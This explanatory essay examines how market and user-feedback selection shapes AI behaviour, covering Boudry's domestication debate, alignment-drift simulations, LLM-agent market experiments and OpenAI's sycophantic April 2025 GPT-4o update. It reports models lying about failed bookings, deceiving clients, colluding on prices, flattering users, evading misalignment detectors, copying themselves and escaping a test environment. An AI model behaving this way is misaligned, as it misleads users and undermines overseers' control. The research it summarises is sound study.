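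Selection can also continue after release. A company might select for docility, but a platform that uses its model might then select for engagement, and criminals might select for the ability to get past filters. Boudry accepts this but attributes the harm to people pursuing profit rather than to blind evolution, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes as addictive as possible. The comparison fits a platform that wants its users hooked, but it fits less well if the platform selects for time spent in conversation and gets emotional dependence that nobody there wanted.

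Boudry published a shorter version of these points as a commentary in PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI will be able to judge only its "phenotype" (its outward behaviour), which limits their ability to test for rare, catastrophic failures. Simple arithmetic supports them. If a model fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. At that rate, a product that handles ten million conversations a day would have about a hundred such failures in that time.

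They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, either without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but say the ability makes an ecosystem scenario possible. They want regulation before the evidence is complete because the worst outcome could be the collapse of society. Boudry distrusts this precautionary reasoning because it ignores the harm of doing without a technology, as when fear of radiation kept countries burning coal and other fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power.

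In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that there are probably limits to what breeders can see and that this is "not without risk", but notes that dog breeders knew nothing about genetics for thousands of years. He still denies that current models deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. That claim is too strong for commercial chatbots. If a version wins users by flattering them or by sounding surer than it should, the company is more likely to keep it and to train later models on its answers.

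A reader of that essay brought up an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was a serious failure of control, but escaped systems would evolve only if they made copies of themselves that varied and passed on their differences.

Boudry supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating AI, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about how close the danger is. In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it comes with measurable thresholds.

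### Kinship, benefits and threats

The Durham philosopher Brendan Kelters argues that AI could stop benefiting people even if no system escaped or became smarter than a human. Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* explains his reasoning about this "systematic alignment decay". Behaviours spread when they help the systems that have them. Selection therefore keeps one party kind to another only if the two are related, or if the recipient can return the kindness or punish unkindness. People and AI systems are not related, and people can reward or punish AI systems only if they have influence over the world they share. As AI spreads and takes over people's roles, they lose that influence, which weakens the pressure on AI to treat them well.

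Hendrycks similarly argues that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them, and that far more capable AI systems might see people the same way. Kelters's argument also explains why domestication works. Friendly dogs do well because people feed them and stop vicious ones from breeding, which amounts to benefits and threats. Kelters and Boudry can agree about how people control AI now and still disagree about whether that control will last.

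The claim that selection removes kindness once nobody rewards it holds only if kindness puts a system at a disadvantage. A considerate habit that carries no disadvantage could still disappear through a redesign or copying errors, though copying errors are unlikely because computers copy a model's weights almost perfectly. Kindness could also survive if the training that makes a model good at its work also makes it considerate. The argument is more convincing for kindness that requires giving up resources, such as leaving people land and electricity that AI systems could use themselves.

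People could plausibly lose influence on average as AI spreads, but a few owners of data centres might gain influence while almost everyone else loses it. AI systems could then remain very helpful to those owners.

Kelters describes the eventual result of selection, infers that people could enter a disastrous state without knowing it, and proposes having as little AI as possible in response. This argument is also hard to test, because the harm may appear only later and so helpful AI today is not evidence against it. Kelters also thinks that the same pressures affect institutions. Kulveit and colleagues develop that idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and spending, and that this dependence shrinks as AI replaces people.

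### When developers select against misalignment

Hendrycks and Kelters both describe conditions that reward harmful traits or stop rewarding good ones. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) considers developers who select against misalignment and still fail. Under its alignment drift hypothesis, an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment, as long as they rely on fixed and unreliable measures. Each modification, such as more training or a longer memory, may shift the system's aims slightly. Developers correct the shifts they detect, but the shifts they miss accumulate.

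Clymer and colleagues raise an objection to their own idea. Random changes might well disturb alignment, but it is unclear why they would lead to hidden misalignment, which, like alignment, is a very particular state. They would need to show that far more possible models are covertly misaligned than aligned, that a model can move from one state to the other without performing worse on the way, and that long training tends to end in whichever state is more common. As far as they know, nobody has tested these claims.

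They simulated 10,000 agents to see how fast such drift might be. All the agents start aligned, and each has its own probability of becoming misaligned at any step. Each is also either detectable or undetectable. At every step, some aligned agents become misaligned, and the program removes the detectable ones. It replaces them with aligned agents, drawing their probability of misalignment and their detectability from the values in the current population.

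The aligned share fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, which is surprisingly slow. The program keeps removing agents that become misaligned quickly, so after *t* steps the typical remaining agent takes about *t* steps to do so. Roughly one in *t* of them therefore changes at each step, and adding up these fractions gives a logarithm:

1/1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*t* ≈ ln *t* + 0.58

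The aligned share falls by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubles. If it fell by three percentage points between steps 10 and 20, it would fall by another three between steps 20 and 40. By step 10,240, after ten doublings, it would have fallen by thirty points in total.

The speed at which hidden misalignment accumulates depends heavily on the starting population. When Clymer and colleagues began with fewer agents that were slow to change, more undetectable misalignment built up before the decline levelled off. The simulation also assumes that some agents are permanently undetectable and that an undetected misaligned agent never changes back. It can show how fast hidden misalignment would accumulate under those rules, but not whether real models follow them.

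A second simulation used a model consisting of just four numbers, trained against a misalignment detector. Each correction made the model more aligned but also made the detector a little less reliable, so misalignment eventually went undetected. With a penalty for weakening the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. A real model would face such a penalty if fooling the detector also damaged the model's ability to do its work.

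Clymer and colleagues then ran a small experiment on real models. They trained Llama-3-70B-instruct on ordinary instruction-following examples that neither encouraged nor discouraged alignment, and gave it dilemmas between obeying the law and protecting itself. Its choices hardly changed. When they did the same with GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which they could not explain. They also note that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero looks mostly benign, although its developers did not train it to be harmless or honest.

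They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents but might apply to more powerful ones. A later post on the same blog, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, raises more concern about changes during use. It argues that largely benign systems could develop dangerous motivations after release, and calls this the most plausible near-term route to AI that consistently works against people.

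### Choosing a model and choosing its traits

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders aim for a particular change, from unconscious selection, in which they simply keep their best animals and the breed changes anyway. He also observed that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and Müller and colleagues made a similar point to Boudry. An AI company that launches whichever candidate model scores highest selects methodically for the behaviours its staff test and unconsciously for everything else. Choosing which model to release therefore does not give the company control over every trait.

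Hendrycks argues that competition largely dictates even the deliberate choices people make about AI. Müller and colleagues warn that breeding AI systems can go wrong even when people fully control reproduction. Kelters argues that controlling each system is not enough, because selection acts on the whole population. Clymer and colleagues show how undetected changes could accumulate but doubt that this is making today's models misaligned.

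Boudry and Friederich emphasise human control, but they agree that market competition can lead to results that none of the companies intended. They mention potato breeders who accidentally produced poisonous varieties by reactivating a dormant gene. In his later essay, Boudry says that companies, regulators and consumers have together pushed AI systems to be so obedient and helpful that they are now "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". However, he and Friederich reject the inference that unintended traits will be selfish ones. Their argument gives no reason to expect that medical warnings would survive a series of updates chosen for user satisfaction, even if a person approved every release.

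## What happens when researchers put language models under market pressure?

Boudry and his critics disagree about how selection will change AI, but researchers can study how it could by building small artificial markets, fixing what those markets pay for and measuring what else changes. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Its AI agents answered arithmetic problems for money and went bankrupt if they lost too much. When the market fined wrong answers, the agents became more accurate. When it charged for the length of answers instead, the answers became shorter and nine in ten were wrong, although accuracy had no price in that market.

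### Twenty agents and a bankruptcy rule

Each run lasts 25 rounds and has 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In every round they all get the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the token market, mistakes cost nothing, but an agent pays one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes.

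When an agent's balance falls below zero, the program removes it. To create a replacement, the program picks one of the five agents with the highest profit per round and has Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". This meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: rewriting creates variation, bankruptcy makes success unequal, and new agents inherit most of a successful prompt.

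Nobody tells the agents what the market pays for or that they can go bankrupt. They get no feedback and have no memory of earlier rounds, and the model that rewrites the prompts isn't given the payment rule either. So no agent can plan for the market or adapt to it.

At first, agents lost about the same amount in both markets. The average agent in the accuracy market got 37% of its answers right and lost 215 units a round. The average agent in the token market used 309 tokens per answer and lost 209 units a round. At either rate, an agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market.

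Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. In the accuracy market, the share of correct answers rose from 37% to 94%, and average length rose from 312 to 443 tokens. In the token market, length fell from 309 to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

Accuracy collapsed because the model multiplies large numbers by writing out the steps. The model ran with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so those steps were part of the answer and cost money. By the final rounds, prompts in the token market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations".

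Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, and differences in token use accounted for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was still 0.78 in populations without selection, so it comes from the way the model works and not from the market. Accuracy fell along with token use, as the equation for correlated traits predicts.

### A population without selection

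The rewriting itself could also have changed accuracy. If Claude tends to add advice such as "work step by step" whenever it rewrites a prompt, agents will become more accurate whatever the market pays for. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a neutral condition with no money and no bankruptcies. In each round the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

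Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%, and length from 310 to 383 tokens. Neither rise was statistically significant, but ten runs are too few to rule out a real effect of rewriting. An AI company that has a model rewrite its system prompts or training examples could see a similar trend from the rewriting itself, even without any selection.

Measured from the first round, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the accuracy market and fell by 27 in the token market. Compared with the neutral populations' final accuracy of 67%, however, the accuracy market finished 27 points higher and the token market 57 points lower. Using only the first round as a baseline would therefore overstate how much selection improved accuracy in the accuracy market and understate how much it reduced accuracy in the token market.

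Both gaps in accuracy were statistically significant, as was the shorter length of the token market's answers. The accuracy market's answers were longer than the neutral ones, but not clearly so, and selection may not have caused the difference. The comparison is also cautious for the accuracy market, where fewer than one agent per round went bankrupt. The neutral populations went through more than twice as much rewriting, which gave any bias in the rewriting more time to build up.

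Family trees show that selection was strong in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, the whole final population descended from one of the 20 original agents, which never happened in the neutral condition. Anything else unique to that agent's prompt could spread too, whether or not it saved tokens.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) also selected among agents, but without a neutral condition. Twelve copies of one model play a game in which an agent can give money to another, which receives twice the amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its money. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

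Under the same selection rule, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative over ten generations in three of five runs, while those based on GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five. Starting conditions may also have mattered. In the three Claude runs where cooperation rose sharply, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its money on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

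Selection may explain little of the contrast between models. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this bias could explain part of the trend. Unlike the arithmetic agents, their agents also knew that only the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it.

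### How far the arithmetic market resembles a real one

The arithmetic experiment shows that selection can push a language model's behaviour far in a direction nobody asked for, even if no agent has any aim of its own. Hendrycks and others had argued this mostly in theory. The experiment does not show that real markets have the same effect.

The token market paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones, so it resembles a business whose customers never check what they buy. Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. But companies do face pressure to keep answers short, because they pay for the computing behind every token. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor performance to survive mainly where customers can't or don't check the work.

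The design also made a clear result more likely. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because other researchers had shown that models calculate better when they write out their steps. They picked problems hard enough to leave room for accuracy to rise or fall, and adjusted the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. They tested only one model, and none of their markets priced both length and accuracy. No one in the simulation could notice the collapse and start fining wrong answers, the kind of correction Boudry and Friederich expect from real developers.

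### Training one model on an audience's choices

The populations of arithmetic agents changed because new agents replaced bankrupt ones, not because any agent changed. AI companies also change a model itself by training it on a score, and this can produce unwanted behaviour without any competition between separate systems. El and Zou (2025) studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

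For each product, candidate or article, the model writes two messages. GPT-4o mini plays twenty people with different life stories, who each choose the one they prefer. Training then makes the model more likely to write messages like the one most of them chose. A second version of the training also teaches the model to predict the comments the simulated people made.

For each task, El and Zou then had GPT-4o check messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for five kinds of harm. The table shows the share of messages in which GPT-4o found each kind.

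| Harm | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
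| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were both for Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after either kind of training. Relative figures can make the increases sound larger than they were. For example, misrepresentation by Qwen rose by 57%, but that was an increase from about 9 misleading pitches to about 15 out of 1,024. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled.

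El and Zou describe the result as a bargain in which models become more successful but less honest and less safe. Their figures only partly support this. After training on choices alone, Qwen misled customers more often without selling more, since it won only 50.08% of sales contests against its untrained version. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. In the version with the 6.3% sales gain, deception rose by only 5.7%.

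The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by demographic details such as age, sex and income, instead of a life story. The models gained about as much approval as before, or more, but harm fell in 7 of the 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism still rose every time. Unsafe encouragement fell in three of four cases, so models do not always need it to gain approval.

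Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches. They saw pairs of pitches, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained on choices and comments, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This test covered only one model and the sales task. GPT-4o had detected misrepresentation in just 2.6% of the trained version's pitches, so most of its advantage must have come from something other than false claims.

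El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on 20 messages for each kind of harm, and the labels mostly agreed. That is a small sample for behaviour this rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, those errors alone could account for Qwen's original rate of 0.91%. The same errors would affect pitches from before and after training, so the increases are more reliable than the rates themselves.

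It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the audience, because El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. Further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the data are harmless, so that control would matter as much here as the neutral condition did in the arithmetic market.

Each model learned from one source of approval in one round of training, so the extra harm is a side effect, like OpenAI's goblin metaphors, rather than a trend produced by selection.

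### Agents with revised instructions

An agent can also change without training if it rewrites its own instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. After a bidding session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its instructions once.

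The paper calls this evolution, although nobody removes losing agents or copies winning ones. The deception also began before the rewrite, as the six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions when their instructions did not mention deception. This rose to between 90% and 98% after the rewrite.

The share of messages containing a falsehood rose more, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5, but that comparison is doubtful. The earlier figure comes from contests in which each bidder sends a single message, so the shares of sessions and messages with a falsehood should be identical. The paper reports falsehoods in 94% of sessions and 64% of messages.

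Ying and colleagues also told agents not to lie. A smaller share of messages then contained falsehoods, but the total number of false claims by Gemini and Kimi rose to more than five per session, compared with about 3.7 when they revised their instructions without guidance. Lying was less risky in the experiment than it would be in most real markets, because clients could not check claims and bidders had no reputation to lose.

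Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, examines price collusion, in which sellers keep prices high by not competing. Two GPT-5.2 agents each sell one product and can see each other's prices but cannot talk. After each set of simulated markets, another model reads the records and improves the advice that both agents share. This model is not allowed to include specific prices or secret messages in the advice.

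Prices were above the competitive level before the agents had any advice. Three rounds of improvement did not significantly raise total profit, but they made prices steadier and brought each agent's profit closer to what it would earn if one company controlled both products. The advice also worked in markets the agents had not seen before. It included instructions to avoid identical prices and to "ratchet" upward when the rival's price rose.

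The model's advice was meant to raise the sellers' combined profit, which is also a cartel's aim. Both agents always had the same advice, so agents with different versions never competed for customers. Real competitors would normally each improve their own instructions for their own benefit. Tian's experiment therefore shows that two agents can follow a strategy good for both sellers without communicating, but not that competition between separately improved agents would lead to one.

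### Training on users' reactions

Companies can also train models on users' reactions. In an early study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, for example, the model learned to tell users that it had made the booking, because users could not see the error and rated honest reports badly.

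Williams and colleagues designed simulated users, some of whom rated a chatbot highly if it encouraged them to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged them while treating everyone else normally. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often missed the change. Filtering out bad examples stopped a booking assistant from lying, but it then began talking users out of making a booking. Because the simulated users were designed to reward such behaviour, the study offers little evidence about how many real people would.

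Later work has examined when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences, makes the model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers are over-represented among high-reward answers. In that case, rewarding approval affects flattery in the same way that the token price affected accuracy.

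That condition may not always hold in practice. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. After the models had learned from example answers, but before any training on preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

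In one of these models, OLMo 3, agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% by the end of a later stage that rewards answers a computer can check. Flattery can thus grow most during a stage that was not designed to please people. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than people's preferences, although a company that trains on its own users' reactions might get a different result.

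Meta tried this with real users of its chatbot, who can react to an answer with a heart emoji and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained versions of a Llama 3 model using these predictions as a reward signal, in addition to the existing signals for helpfulness and safety.

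In a live A/B test with at least a million requests per version, a model trained with a small weight on users' heart reactions received 9.7% more hearts than one trained without them, and a model trained with a larger weight received 28% more. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. In offline tests, both models scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the one trained without hearts. The heart predictor sometimes marked down justified refusals, because people rarely like being refused. Users also often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and a model trained too heavily on hearts repeatedly ended its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!"

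The predictor also worked on models that Meta had not trained to collect hearts. Across ten earlier versions, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts among users. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using it, together with checks on safety, helpfulness and accuracy, to block releases that users would like less. They warn that on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone. If a company followed this advice, cheerful updates would have an advantage in each release decision, even if nobody trained for cheerfulness again.

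## How did ChatGPT become more flattering in April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI, like Meta, used its customers' reactions to train a chatbot. The resulting version of ChatGPT flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. These sources make it the best documented case of a product update that favoured a behaviour nobody had asked for.

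### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could tell that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

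The new version complimented users, but OpenAI acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a milder example, in which a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT answered that it had potential.

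The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

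A modest change in how reward signals are weighted can reverse which answers training rewards. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2 points, even though users' opinions are the same.

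It is still uncertain how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and added that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an OpenAI designer who said the system message at launch had unintended effects. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining the model without the ratings, which would have separated their effect from that of other factors.

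### Why the flattering version won

The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. Staff were already researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI launched the update because the users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

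Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many variants of GPT-4o, kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Users preferred the answers of one variant, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH praised users and prolonged conversations too readily, but OpenAI chose it anyway because of its performance figures.

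Parts of this story rest on unnamed sources. Four employees described the result on daily return, three described an internal chat channel about the problem, and a member of Model Behavior described the team's verdict. OpenAI confirms that the A/B test went well, that some testers had doubts, and that it launched anyway. It lists usage patterns among the things A/B tests measure but doesn't say that daily return decided the launch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI began tracking in early 2023 how often people used the product, and that this was controversial inside the company at the time.

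The choice among finalists probably explains only part of the flattery. If there were five finalists, the best would score 1.16 standard deviations above their average. With the correlation of 0.2 used in the earlier example, choosing it would raise flattery by 0.23 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice. Even a perfect correlation would raise it by only 1.16. More likely, training on the new reward signals had already made most of the finalists more flattering as a side effect, and the A/B test then selected one of the most flattering of these candidate updates.

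People liked HH in a test but mocked it after launch, perhaps because many mildly pleased users can outweigh a few appalled ones when ratings are added up, and because users can tire of praise over time. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Most users may have continued to like HH, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to the company's most vocal users. If so, OpenAI corrected the problem by overriding its satisfaction figures rather than by measuring satisfaction better.

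### The version that replaced it

The rollback restored a version from late March, called GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

HH does not meet the definition of behavioural drift. OpenAI had not aimed for flattery, which its published model guidelines discouraged, but the change was abrupt and lasted only a few days. The earlier rise in flattery fits better, because it seems to have built up over more than one update and GPT-4o remained the default model until August. After April, though, OpenAI knew about the problem and accepted it, at least for a time, in exchange for the other improvements.

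Nobody outside OpenAI can now measure how ChatGPT's flattery grew. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that OpenAI's most recent fixed snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. Developers could reach later versions only through a name whose underlying model could change, and OpenAI removed that name in February 2026.

A slower change might well have gone uncorrected. Altman and other leaders were warned in March by emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company still launched HH a month later. A public outcry prompted the rollback, and people protested because ChatGPT had changed sharply overnight. If the same rise in flattery had come in ten steps, each A/B test would have compared a version with a slightly less flattering one, and users would have had little to protest about.

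OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Nobody can tell from these cases how much the updates contributed, because reporters found them individually and there is no count from before the updates for comparison. One of the people who died, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and died in April, before OpenAI released HH, so that update did not contribute to the death.

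### The demand for GPT-4o's return

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had made less sycophantic. Many users were angry. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days Altman promised to bring the old model back, and paying subscribers could choose it again.

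Some of the anger was about the loss of choice. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* summarises a Syracuse University analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment to the model, but the main reason for the collective protest, according to the study, was the forced switch. A company might therefore meet less resistance when it corrects a popular behaviour if it leaves the old version available for a while.

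A Harvard-led study in *Nature Human Behaviour* compared this reaction with an earlier one. In February 2023, the AI companion app Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Julian De Freitas and colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users described their chatbot as "gone" or as someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed".

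The stronger reaction among Replika users fits an earlier survey, reported in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), in which active users said they felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. But Reddit posts are a poor guide to the average customer, because people who are upset have more reason to post. The study also measured words, not clinical symptoms. The GPT-5 launch brought complaints about access to less capable models as well, so some of the extra negativity was unrelated to grief.

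Such reactions put pressure on a company to undo its correction. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI, writing that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries again rely on four unnamed employees for this account. However, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

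OpenAI chose to restore warmth, so the change is not drift unless sycophancy also rose unintentionally. This matters for judging OpenAI's later models, because a company can intend to restore only warmth and still bring back sycophancy with it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This figure understates the model's appeal, since free users could not choose it and subscribers had to select it by hand. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes other users' attempts to build their own versions. Several wrongful-death lawsuits also named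 the model. Users' affection gave OpenAI a reason to keep GPT-4o and the lawsuits gave it a reason to retire it, but the company has not said how much the lawsuits influenced its decision.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try models early, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and announce even subtle updates. Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts doubted small fixes would be enough. They saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem and thought removing it would require larger changes in how companies train models.

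GPT-5 was a clear improvement on GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, an entry on a site that collects benchmark results, reports that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users in preliminary tests of GPT-5. In an independent study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model play users with delusions, conspiracy theories or strange scientific ideas, and research assistants graded ChatGPT's side of each 20-turn conversation. Weighted by severity, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5 in the ordinary chat interface, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

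This comparison covered only 14 conversations per model in the chat interface, and the human graders agreed with each other only moderately. The result may also depend on the test date. In mid-August, the version of GPT-5 available through OpenAI's developer service showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, but in early October the version under the same name showed roughly the reverse. GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o followed months of public criticism and lawsuits, so Kirgis and colleagues think it shows that companies' policies can influence sycophancy.

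In April 2025, OpenAI's A/B test with real users had mainly shown that they liked the update. By 2026 the company was also checking for unsafe answers during such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which documents the safety tests of the default model released that May, reports no increase in unsafe answers. It also describes tests using long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but the difference was not significant.

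The card's safety section gives no separate score for sycophancy. Four weeks after the launch, OpenAI replaced the model with a revised one that a research lead said was less sycophantic, among other improvements, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. So the company was still working on the problem a year after the rollback, and it was willing to ship a model that it soon found it could make less sycophantic.

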